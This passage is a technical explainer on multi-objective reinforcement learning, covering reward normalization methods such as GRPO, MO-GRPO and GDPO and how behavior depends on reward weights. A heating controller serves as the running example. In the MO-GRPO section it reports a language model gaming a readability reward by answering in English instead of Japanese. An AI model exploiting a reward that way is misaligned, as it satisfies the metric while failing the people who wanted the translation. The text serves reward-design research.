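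Removing dominated policies before scaling would fix this case but not the general problem. A policy that uses 40 kWh and eliminates discomfort is Pareto-optimal, and adding it to the original three would raise the rate to 0.78. High would win again, and the new policy would come last. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning than in a comparison of a few fixed options, because an untrained agent tries many very bad actions. The choice between two good policies can then depend on how bad the worst early run was.

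In swing weighting, a person at least sees each objective's range before setting the weights. Here the engineer set the weights to 0.55 and 0.45 once, and the ranges changed afterwards.

Min-max scaling is still used. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train robot controllers on recorded behavior and scale the returns so that 1 is the best value for a given set of preferences. They then give the controller a target scaled return of 1 on every objective, with the preference weights as a separate input.

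### Standard deviations and drift

The range depends on just two extreme values. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the values typically spread around their average, uses all of them:

x′ = (x − mean) / standard deviation

*Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares this with min-max scaling and with a "robust" version designed to withstand outliers. The robust version proved the most useful, because a robot that falls over gets a huge penalty and a few falls can distort the statistics that the other two methods use. But if nearly all runs end up doing the same thing, the robust version's divisor approaches zero, as does the standard deviation, and the scaled values become extremely large. Min-max scaling is more stable in that situation.

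Software usually recalculates the standard deviation during training, so the exchange rate changes. Suppose the weights are equal, and early in training energy varies by 6 kWh from run to run and discomfort by 12 kelvin-hours. The rate is 6 / 12 = 0.5 kWh per kelvin-hour. Later, the agent has learned to keep the house warm on most days, and the figures are 4.5 kWh and 3 kelvin-hours. The rate is now 1.5, so the agent has a stronger incentive to use energy for comfort even though the house is already comfortable most of the time. The extra heating can raise the rate further by making discomfort vary even less.

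Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, met this problem while training a language model to answer medical questions. Their rewards included simple yes-or-no checks and scores from several learned models. In early training the policy changes fast, so the mean and standard deviation of each reward fluctuate, and the policy oscillates as its target moves. Their remedy, reference-frozen normalization, is to run the starting model on a large set of questions before training begins, record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each reward, and use those numbers from then on:

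r′ = clip( (r − μ) / σ, −δ, δ )

The clip function cuts off anything beyond ±δ, for instance ±5. Freezing the statistics stops the drift and lets an engineer calculate and check the exchange rate. It doesn't make the rate correct, because the ratio of two standard deviations depends on how much the starting model's answers happened to vary, which has little to do with what patients need. Clipping at ±5 also gives an answer ten standard deviations worse than average the same score as one that is five worse, so a disastrous error is penalized no more than a bad one.

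### Limiting each objective's influence

In their 2020 work, Abdolmaleki and colleagues tried to do without reward scales. Their algorithm, multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MO-MPO), replaces each weight with a limit on how far an objective may pull the policy in one update. The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Each update has three steps:

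1. For each objective k, estimate Qₖ(s, a), the average return on that objective after taking action a in state s.
2. For each objective, find the action probabilities qₖ that raise Qₖ the most while staying within a KL divergence of εₖ from the current policy π.
3. Train a new policy to match all of the qₖ at once.

The second step has an exact solution,

qₖ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( Qₖ(s, a) / ηₖ )

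where the algorithm calculates the "temperature" ηₖ from the limit εₖ. If someone multiplies the reward for objective k by 20, then ηₖ also becomes 20 times as large and the result stays the same. With a weighted sum, as *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out, the objectives go into the exponent together and share one temperature, so nothing cancels.

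Abdolmaleki and colleagues demonstrated this with a choice between three actions and two objectives. When the objectives had comparable rewards, weights and limits led to similar policies. When the first objective's rewards were multiplied by 20, the agent with weights switched to the best action for that objective, even with a weight of 0.1 on it and 0.9 on the second. MO-MPO's choices did not change. In the humanoid running task, they made the energy penalty ten times as large. Agents trained on weighted sums no longer ran well, while MO-MPO could still find policies that did.

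MO-MPO has an exchange rate as well, which a short calculation brings out. For a small limit, the KL divergence of qₖ from π is about σₖ² / (2ηₖ²), where σₖ is the standard deviation of Qₖ over the actions the policy might take. Setting this equal to εₖ gives

ηₖ ≈ σₖ / √(2εₖ)

so the update favours actions with a high total of √(2εₖ) · Qₖ/σₖ. This is a weighted sum of objectives divided by their standard deviations. Making one limit five times as large as another gives its objective only about 2.2 times the weight, and the rate drifts as the σₖ change. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say themselves that the method can be seen as adaptive normalization, and that a set of limits does not correspond to any particular set of weights.

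"A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization" argues that limits on each objective's influence are easier to choose because the designer doesn't need to know the size of each reward. This is an advantage when those sizes are arbitrary. But if all the available actions use nearly the same amount of energy, MO-MPO will magnify the tiny differences until energy's influence on the policy reaches its limit, even though a resident would probably prefer to ignore such small differences.

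### GRPO and rewards that vary more

Much of the recent work on rescaling concerns language models. A company might want a model that solves mathematics problems correctly, keeps its answers short and puts them in a certain format, with a separate reward for each. A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of responses, or rollouts, to the same prompt. Each response j gets a reward Rⱼ, and GRPO calculates its advantage, which says how much better it is than the rest of the group:

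Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up first, so R = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of reward k within the group, σ_R that of the total, and zₖ = (rₖ − mean of rₖ)/σₖ the reward rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Substituting these into the formula gives

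A = (w₁σ₁/σ_R) z₁ + … + (wₙσₙ/σ_R) zₙ

Each reward's influence on the advantage is therefore proportional to its weight times its standard deviation. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for the correlation between a reward and the advantage. In the paper's example, two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The formula gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second reward.

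Ichihara and colleagues consider this a flaw, but whether it is one depends on what the rewards measure. If a point is worth the same on both rewards, a reward that varies by five points among the responses should count for more than one that varies by one point. The imbalance is a mistake only when the points aren't comparable, as with scores from two separately trained models.

GRPO's division by σ_R causes a different problem. It scales all the rewards for one prompt equally, which preserves the exchange rate within a group, but every group has its own divisor. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses, the division preserves only which one scored higher. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points and good formatting earns 1. On one prompt the two responses differ only in correctness, and on another they differ only in formatting.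 GRPO gives both differences the same weight, although the first is ten times as large.

Small divisors also magnify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error in the update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. When two rewards conflict, their sum can vary little even though each one varies a lot. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as one reason to normalize each reward separately.

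### MO-GRPO: equal influence for every reward

Ichihara and colleagues change the order of operations. For each prompt, MO-GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward, divides by that reward's own standard deviation, and only then adds the results:

A = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ

If n rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√n with the advantage, or 0.71 when there are two. Multiplying a reward by any positive number doesn't change these correlations.

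One test of MO-GRPO was translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score penalized difficult Japanese words. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid the penalty by writing in English, which raised its readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and accuracy 0.66. Another language model judged the MO-GRPO translations better than the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO. In translation into Chinese, 69% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO.

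GRPO did worse than MO-GRPO largely because English text could get the maximum readability score. Ichihara and colleagues closed most of the gap by adding a penalty for output in the wrong language. With the penalty, only 1.2% of GRPO's translations were in the wrong language, and the judge preferred them to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74% for MO-GRPO.

In another test relevant to drift, they measured the mean and variance of each reward on translation data from 2021 and kept those values fixed during training. This worked almost as well as recalculating them for every group, which suggests that a reasonable scale matters more than constant updating. They also report that the statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make learning with fixed values unstable.

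Designers sometimes want one objective to have more influence than another. In a test on general instructions, one reward measured quality and tended to favour long responses, while the other favoured responses close to a reference length. GRPO raised the Llama model's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO barely changed the scores, ending at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the best behaviour when two rewards conflict and both matter, but they acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when one objective, such as safety, should take priority. A designer who would gladly trade some length accuracy for quality would also disagree that MO-GRPO's behaviour was best here.

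### GDPO: weights after normalization

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed a similar method at the chip company NVIDIA and added weights. Group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO) works like this:

1. For each prompt, normalize each reward within the group of responses, as in MO-GRPO.
2. Multiply each normalized reward by its weight and add the results.
3. Normalize these totals again over the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

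The last step uses the same numbers for every prompt in the batch, so the exchange rates come from the first two.

Liu and colleagues explain the difference from GRPO with two responses and two rewards, each of which is either 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1) and GRPO's advantages are (−0.71, 0.71). If the second response earns both rewards, the totals are (0, 2) but the advantages are still (−0.71, 0.71). GDPO gives (−0.71, 0.71) in the first case and (−1.41, 1.41) in the second, so satisfying both rewards produces a stronger push. (They also claim that GDPO separates three responses with rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), but by their own formulas the two normalized rewards cancel and every advantage is zero.)

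Leaving out the division would also separate the two cases, so they tried that too. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct formatting, and GDPO reached 32.8% and 80.7%. Without the division, GRPO reached 29.3% accuracy and never learned the format.

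On mathematics problems, the model earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both counts, though training with either method made the model less accurate. GDPO's advantage is less consistent elsewhere. GRPO was slightly more accurate on some of the easier benchmarks. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained models of four sizes to write code, and GRPO and GDPO had almost the same average scores at three of those sizes.

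### What happened when the weights changed

Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length to see whether the model would prioritize correctness. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for length. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On AIME, the share of responses over the length limit moved by no more than 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. That share clearly rose only at 0.25, for both methods.

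Their explanation is that a short answer is much easier to write than a correct one, so the model learns to be brief first, almost regardless of how the rewards are weighted. In training curves for a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell.

Looking for ties, as in the audit of driving rewards, suggests a simpler explanation: a model that stays brief at a length weight of 0.5 may just be maximizing the weighted sum. At a weight of 1, a short wrong answer scores the same as a long correct one. In general, exceeding the limit raises the expected score only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the weight. At 0.5, the extra tokens would have to add more than 50 percentage points, which few problems allow. At 0.25, they would have to add more than 25, which may be possible on some hard competition problems.

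GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation within a group of responses, so its exchange rate also depends on how many responses succeed. For a reward of 0 or 1 with success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct and 15 are short enough. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.24, so with equal weights, being short is worth about twice as much as being correct. Halving the weight on length only makes the two roughly equal.

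Liu and colleagues had more success after they changed the reward so that only correct answers could receive the length reward. A short wrong answer now scores 0, a long correct one scores 1, and a short correct one scores 1 plus the weight on length. Suppose a hard problem has a 10% chance of a correct short answer and a 30% chance of a correct long one. At a weight of 1, the short attempt scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on average and the long one scores 0.3, so the long attempt is better even at full weight. Under the original reward, the short attempt would have averaged 1.1 and the long one 0.3.

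With GDPO and the new reward, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model, and 12.3% of responses exceeded the length limit. With GRPO, accuracy was 53.3% and 29.2% of responses exceeded the limit. The effect of the weights also became more predictable, as the share of long responses rose steadily for both methods when the weight on length was lowered from 1 to 0.25.

### Rewards that are almost at their maximum

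When rewards are normalized separately, a reward that nearly every response earns has a small standard deviation, so the few failures get a large penalty, as in the example with 15 short responses out of 16. The reward keeps its influence until no response in the group fails, and then has none.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight of a reward as it approaches its maximum. They calculate its saturation s, which is the average reward in the batch on a scale from 0 at the lowest possible value to 1 at the highest, and replace the weight w with

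w · (1 − s)^γ

where γ controls the strength of the effect. If formatting averages 0.95, correctness averages 0.4 and γ is 1, the weights shrink by factors of 0.05 and 0.6, so formatting loses influence relative to correctness by a factor of 12. In mathematics tests, this improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on a single training run per method.

The designer's stated limits set the scale, so bad responses can't widen it, but the exchange rate still changes throughout training by design. Wang and colleagues point out that the formula assumes each reward can reach its maximum. A reward that can never rise above 0.6 keeps 40% of its weight permanently. The method also doesn't guarantee that a reward stays high after its weight has fallen.

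### Equalizing rewards or preserving their ratios

Robotics offers the clearest contrast to MO-GRPO and GDPO. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, train robots with many reward terms, some for the task and others for smooth or efficient movement. They calculate a separate advantage for each term and normalize, but they divide all the terms by one shared number:

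A′ₖ = (Aₖ − mean of Aₖ) / √(sum of all entries of C)

C is the table of variances and covariances of the separate advantages. Adding up all its entries gives the variance of their total, so the total ends up with a standard deviation of 1. A term that was ten times as large as another is still ten times as large afterwards. Munn and colleagues chose this because normalizing each term separately would erase the relative sizes. And since the divisor covers the whole batch, they avoid GRPO's habit of rescaling every prompt differently. (The weights do not have the last word, though. When a movement term would pull the policy against a task term, the method removes the conflicting part of the movement term.)

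The choice between the two approaches depends on whether the designer chose the reward sizes deliberately. If a designer has worked out that one collision cancels out 2,000 km of progress and set the rewards accordingly, separate normalization would discard that judgement. But a designer who combines scores from two learned models may not know what a point on either is worth. The original sizes are then arbitrary, and giving both scores equal influence is a reasonable starting point.

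*PackFlow* (Subramanian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the second kind from materials science. It trains a model to propose crystal structures, with one reward for low energy and another for small forces on the atoms. Both rewards are rough indicators of whether a crystal is stable, and their sizes differ between molecules, so a fixed exchange rate between them means little. The method normalizes each reward within a group of candidates for the same crystal, then adds them with weights λ and 1 − λ. As λ increases from 0 to 1, the results change smoothly. The share of structures with overlapping atoms rises from 1.53% to 1.71%, and the structures get slightly closer to those found in experiments.

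Equalizing works less well when one reward matters much more than the rest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, describes a GDPO run with five reward channels that failed, and attributes the failure to the correctness signal being diluted by the other four. Correctness would supply only a fifth of the variance under Ichihara and colleagues' formula if the five rewards were uncorrelated. Three other variants also failed, partly for technical reasons such as running out of memory, and none beat an approach that counted secondary rewards only when the answer was correct.

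Xu and colleagues had a similar experience when they went beyond equal scales and used a controller to adjust the weights continuously, so that every reward contributed the same amount to the total. The model learned formatting easily, so its formatting score rose and the controller cut the weight on that reward. The model then forgot the formatting and had to relearn it. Some abilities collapsed partway through training. Xu and colleagues replaced equal contributions with a scheme that, among other things, gives more weight to rewards far below their target and to those where the model appears unsafe. On 100 hard medical questions, doctors found 9 severe errors in the answers of the model trained with the new scheme, compared with 21 for the model trained with equal contributions.

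CorrGRPO, from Hu and colleagues, leaves the weighted sum of rewards as the designer wrote it and changes only the shared divisor, which it calculates from the correlations between rewards so that one large reward can't dominate it. In their coding task, passing all the tests has a weight of 0.60 and correct formatting 0.05, and CorrGRPO preserves that 12 to 1 ratio. The largest model solved an average of 51.5% of problems with CorrGRPO, compared with 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. Preserving the ratios can't fully explain the improvement, since GRPO also preserves them within each group.

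To choose between the two approaches, a designer can imagine that a colleague has multiplied one reward by 20. The software should cancel that factor if it only changes the units, and keep it if it means the objective now matters 20 times as much. In both cases, the published description of the reward should include the divisors, because a reader can't recover the exchange rate from the weights alone.

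## Testing how far behavior depends on the weights

Nobody knows an exchange rate exactly. A resident who ignores ranges can give 0.28 kWh per kelvin-hour on one questionnaire and 0.57 on another. An engineer can find out whether that uncertainty matters by training agents with different weights and comparing their behavior. A weight may grow many times over without changing the agent's behavior, and then a further 2% increase may change it completely.

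### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Let w be the weight on discomfort in kWh per kelvin-hour. The weighted total for each heating policy is then a straight line in w, with 2 + 40w for Low, 10 + 25w for Medium and 20 + 2w for High. The best policy at any weight is the one with the lowest total.

| w | Low | Medium | High | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.00 | 12.50 | 20.20 | Low |
| 0.47 | 20.80 | 21.75 | 20.94 | Low |
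| 0.48 | 21.20 | 22.00 | 20.96 | High |
| 1.00 | 42.00 | 35.00 | 22.00 | High |

Low is optimal until w reaches 18/38 = 0.474, where its line crosses High's, and High is optimal above that. Medium is never optimal because its line always lies above at least one of the other two. Raising w from 0.01 to 0.47 therefore doesn't change the behavior, but raising it from 0.47 to 0.48 increases energy use from 2 to 20 kWh a day and cuts discomfort from 40 to 2 kelvin-hours.

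The same pattern holds for any finite set of policies. As Roijers and colleagues explain, each policy's weighted value is linear in the weights, so the best value is piecewise linear, with one segment for each policy that is best for some weights. Behavior stays constant along a segment and changes abruptly where two segments meet. The best value doesn't jump there, because the two policies tie. In the table, the lowest cost goes from 20.80 to 20.96 at the switch, so a plot of the total would show nothing unusual where the house starts using ten times as much energy.

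Having more policies to choose from can make the jumps smaller. Suppose the controller could reach any combination in which energy times discomfort equals 80. The optimal policy then uses √(80w) kWh and leaves √(80/w) kelvin-hours of discomfort, so doubling the weight always raises energy use by 41% and cuts discomfort by 29%. The change is gradual because the front is strongly curved. If the policies lay along an almost straight line, a tiny change in weight could still move the controller from one end to the other.

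Thresholds in the reward also cause jumps. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark about allocating resources to production, includes an objective that stays at zero until output exceeds five units. Sharp objectives like this can leave large gaps between neighbouring points on the front, and agents learned such fronts less accurately and less consistently than smooth ones.

Some algorithms use entropy regularization, a bonus for acting randomly, to reduce sudden jumps in behavior. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that the best policy then changes continuously with the reward. The change can still be steep if the bonus is small.

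### Near a switch, chance decides

At w = 0.47, Low beats High by 0.14 kWh out of about 21, which is less than 1%. A learning agent has to estimate such gaps from noisy experience. Suppose its estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 kWh. At a weight of 0.3, the true gap is 6.6 kWh, so practically every training run ends with Low. At 0.45, the gap is 0.9 kWh and 18% of runs end with High. That share rises to 44% at 0.47. At that weight, the outcome depends largely on the random seed, the number that determines chance events such as the network's starting values and the agent's random choices of action.

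Averaging over runs hides this. If half the runs use 2 kWh and the other half use 20, the average is 11 kWh with 21 kelvin-hours of discomfort. No agent behaved that way, but the average looks like a reasonable compromise, close to Medium. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends reporting how much individual agents vary, since a confidence interval around the mean shows only how precise the estimate of the mean is.

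A few runs can also agree by luck. At an exact tie between two outcomes, three runs all end the same way one time in four, and five runs one time in 16. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimated the spread of results from 250 samples per setting and often found two peaks. In one of its tasks, an experimenter with three runs would most likely see only the higher peak. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence interval on two tasks was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three happened to agree.

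### A test procedure

An engineer can test a weight as follows:

1. Write the current weight as an exchange rate and freeze any automatic rescaling, which could otherwise cancel the changes.
2. Multiply and divide the weight by factors such as 2, 4 and 8, keeping everything else fixed. Also try a weight of zero.
3. Train agents with several seeds at each weight, and with extra seeds at the current one.
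4. Plot every run separately, with each objective in its own unit.
5. Where neighbouring weights give clearly different results, calculate the weight at which the two policies tie, and train there too.
6. Compare each change with the variation between seeds, and watch what the agents do.

In the heating example, dividing and multiplying the starting weight of 0.3 by 2 and 4 gives weights of 0.075, 0.15, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. Daily energy use at these weights is 2, 2, 2, 20 and 20 kWh, so the jump lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and the fifth step then gives a tie at 0.474. An engineer who varied the weight by only 10% would have seen no change and might have concluded that the weight doesn't matter. Once the tie is known, the residents don't need to give an exact rate and can just say whether avoiding ten kelvin-hours is worth more or less than 4.7 kWh.

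The fifth step can also run automatically. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) describes an algorithm that repeatedly trains at "corner weights", weightings at which some of its existing policies score equally, until none are left to test. The number of corner weights is finite, so the algorithm eventually finishes with a best policy for every weighting. The proof assumes that each training run finds the true optimum, which noisy training can't guarantee.

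Changing the weights by large factors matters because small effects take many runs to detect. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect, the usual statistical standards require about 16(σ/Δ)² runs per setting. *What Broke & Why* reports a σ of about 5 percentage points, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per setting, and a 2-point difference takes about 99. A jump of 18 kWh would be detectable after a handful of runs. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) found that results at adjacent settings of algorithm parameters such as the learning rate mostly overlapped across seeds.

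Repeated runs at the current weight show which changes are too small to interpret. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) repeated its default settings with three seeds, and the scores on one mathematics test spanned 4.2 points. It warns against treating smaller differences between single runs as improvements. Changing the seed can even affect behavior more than replacing the whole reward. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 on one measure of behavior, a wider spread than the difference between the averages for two rewards.

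The last step includes watching the agents, because policies with similar returns can behave differently. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) compared 160 policies for a simulated hopping robot. Two neighboring policies on the Pareto front had similar returns, but one lunged forward with its torso while the other stayed more upright and moved more smoothly. This difference would matter to an engineer who cares about motor wear.

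Mone and colleagues also repeat a common warning that small changes in weights can produce very different policies. In their own two robot tasks, most neighbouring policies on the front behaved alike. This is only indirect evidence against the warning, because a small change in weights can lead to a distant point on the front, as in the heating example.

### Weights that changed the outcome

A real example of a jump comes from a problem much like the heating controller. In *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) trained agents to heat and cool a simulated bedroom, using a model fitted to more than three years of data from a Swiss apartment. The reward subtracted the number of degrees outside the comfort range and λ times the power used. The original λ made one kilowatt as bad as half a degree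 outside the range, an exchange rate of 2 kWh per kelvin-hour. They then changed λ by powers of two.

| Weight on energy | kWh per kelvin-hour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| λ/16 to 2λ | 32 to 1 | Near the best possible trade-off |
| 4λ | 0.5 | Very little energy, comfort not much better than with simple rules |
| 8λ | 0.25 | Never uses energy |

Within the 32-fold range in the first row, each reduction in λ raised energy use and improved comfort only slightly. At least part of the collapse was probably a failure of learning, although not heating at all could be the right response to a high enough weight on energy. Di Natale and colleagues calculated the best results a controller could achieve if it knew the future weather, and their agents fell further short of these when trained to use very little energy.

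The sweep used one seed, but the study also trained ten agents at the original λ. Most reached a best reward between −2.25 and −2.3, and one reached only −2.51. This agent was still close to the Pareto front but used less energy and caused more discomfort, so chance variation in training had much the same effect as a higher λ.

In robot steering, the range of good weights was much narrower. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, adjusted the planned movements of trained robot policies at run time, without further learning. In one simulated task, an arm had to move a rod past six cylinders through the gaps a user had requested. Each adjustment lowered a weighted sum of two penalties, one for missing the requested gaps and one, with weight w, for coming close to a cylinder. They tried weights from 0.001 to 1,000, and only w = 1 gave a 100%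 success rate. At 0.01 the rate was 45%. At 10 and above it was 90%, but the arm largely stopped following the requested route.

The best weight also changed with the step size, which sets how far each adjustment moves the path.

| Step size | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.6% | 100% | 89.4% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 77.2% |
| 32 | 73.3% | 55.6% | 52.8% |

A weight chosen because it works well can partly compensate for settings such as step size, so it may stop working when somebody changes them. Step size has nothing to do with what the user wants, and it does not change where the minimum of a weighted sum is.

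Jia and How found an even sharper jump in a toy problem with walls, a lawn and a destination. With weights of 30 on walls and 3 on the lawn, no path entered a wall, but 189 of 200 paths did when they raised the lawn weight to 10. They also point out that a cost can vary in size between episodes, since a long delivery route can cross far more lawn than a short one. A weight that keeps the robot off impassable kerbs on a short trip may therefore fail on a long one, so they argue for ranking the costs in strict order instead.

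### Weights that made little difference

Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control*, trained agents to reduce heat transfer through a simulated layer of fluid by adjusting the temperature along its floor. Two penalties encouraged smooth control, one across neighbouring segments of the floor and one over time. The table shows the results of making the first penalty's weight ten times larger and ten times smaller. Without control, heat transfer was 2.48.

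| Weight on smoothness across the floor | Heat transfer | Roughness |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, range of three seeds | 1.834–2.111 | 0.568–0.687 |
| One tenth | 1.879 | 0.729 |
| Ten times | 1.904 | 0.245 |

Heat transfer varied less across this hundredfold range of weights than between seeds at the normal weight. Changing the other penalty's weight had a similarly small effect. But changing the first penalty's weight lowered roughness well below the range for the three seeds, which a plot of heat transfer alone would not show. Each changed weight had only one run. The penalties also acted directly on the policy's training loss, outside the reward, so weights inside a reward might behave differently.

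Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProSR*, varied the weights on two penalties used to train a model to answer spatial questions about images. One penalized reasoning that followed the same pattern when a blank image replaced the real one, and the other penalized uncertainty that rose towards the end of the reasoning. They set each weight in turn to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the average score stayed between 68.5 and 69.3. They conclude that the method is reasonably stable, but they report no variation between seeds for this comparison, and the largest weight they tested was only four times the smallest.

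Their other results show why a sweep should include zero. Removing the first penalty lowered the score to 66.4, and removing the second lowered it to 67.1. Including each penalty therefore appeared to matter more than its exact weight. This may be partly because they trained with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. If all the answers to a question are correct and differ only in one penalty, the division cancels that penalty's weight, so weights of 0.05 and 0.2 produce the same update.

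### What makes a weight matter

The most direct comparison of sensitive and insensitive weights comes from a simulated running robot. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, added three hints to the reward, for an upright body, a certain height and well-aligned joints. They used each hint in two forms. The direct form paid the agent at every step for being in a good position, as measured by a score Φ. The potential-based form paid only for improvement:

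γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With γ = 1, which Jeon and colleagues used for this term, the payments over an episode add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), because everything in between cancels. An agent can't collect more by holding a good position for longer, so even a large weight gives it little reason to run differently. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based terms leave the best policy unchanged. (Setting γ to 1 here while discounting the other rewards gives up the exact guarantee, but it made training more stable.)

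Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each hint from 0.1 to 10 times its tuned value. With high weights on the direct form, the robot followed the hint but ran less well. The hint for an upright body did the most harm, since running naturally involves leaning and swaying. Performance with the potential-based form was far less sensitive to the weight.

This suggests that a weight matters most when its term can make a substantially different behavior worthwhile. In the bedroom, an agent can avoid the whole energy penalty by doing nothing, which becomes worthwhile once the penalty's weight is high enough. The convection penalties mostly determined which policy scored best among those that reduced heat flow about equally well. In ProSR, each penalty could subtract at most 0.2 points, so if a correct answer earns 1, a penalized correct answer still scores well above a wrong one.

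The explanation fits all these cases, but only Jeon and colleagues changed the kind of term while keeping the task the same. The other studies differ in their tasks, algorithms and ranges of weights, and testing a narrow range can make any weight seem to have little effect on behavior. The length weight in the GDPO experiments had little effect until it fell to a quarter of its original value. If Di Natale and colleagues had only halved and doubled λ, as Li and colleagues did with their weights, they would have found near-optimal agents at every setting and missed the agent that never turned the heating on.

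## Optimal trade-offs that no weighting selects

Medium is Pareto-optimal but unsupported, meaning that no set of linear weights makes it the heating controller's best choice. This applies to deterministic policies, since an agent that may choose at random has more options.

### Why Medium always loses

Let w again be the weight on discomfort, in kWh per kelvin-hour. Medium uses 8 kWh more than Low and removes 15 kelvin-hours of discomfort, so it beats Low only if w is above 8/15 = 0.533. High uses another 10 kWh and removes another 23 kelvin-hours, so Medium beats High only if w is below 10/23 = 0.435. No weight meets both conditions, so Medium always loses to at least one of the others, and it loses to both when w is between 0.435 and 0.533. At the switching weight of 0.474, Low and High tie at a weighted total of 20.9 kWh, while Medium's total is 21.8 kWh.

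The two fractions are the energy used per kelvin-hour of discomfort removed. Going from Low to Medium takes 0.533 kWh per kelvin-hour, but going from Medium to High takes only 0.435 kWh. A weighted sum gives every kelvin-hour the same weight, so any weighting that favors Medium over Low also favors High over Medium.

No weight selects Medium at 10 kWh, but it fails by a small margin. If it used 9 kWh, any weight between 0.467 and 0.478 would select it. An engineer who tried weights in steps of 0.1 would still miss it, but a fine enough search would find it. Rescaling the objectives doesn't help Medium at 10 kWh, since it only changes the weights.

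If every kelvin-hour is worth the same amount of energy to the resident, they lose nothing by never seeing Medium. But if the house has no grid connection and its solar panels supply 12 kWh a day, High is impossible, and Medium leaves 15 kelvin-hours less discomfort than Low.

Roijers and colleagues give a similar example about mining. One site yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and a third yields some of both but less overall. Suppose the first two sites yield 10 kg each and the third yields 4 kg of each mineral. If the prices per kg sum to 1, the third site is always worth 4, while the better of the other two is worth at least 5. No pair of prices therefore makes the third site the most valuable, but the owner may reasonably prefer it because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals.

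### Sliding a line across the policies

We can see why this happens by plotting each policy as a point, with energy on the horizontal axis and discomfort on the vertical axis. Better policies lie further down and to the left. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Lowering the total slides the line down and to the left without tilting it, so the policy with the lowest total is the last one the line touches.

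The convex hull of the points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. However the line is tilted, it last touches the hull on its lower-left edge. For the heating controller, that edge runs straight from Low to High, and Medium lies just inside it. With three objectives, the line becomes a plane, and the same argument applies.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, "convex hull" usually has a narrower meaning than in geometry. Roijers and colleagues use it for the set of policies that are best under some weights:

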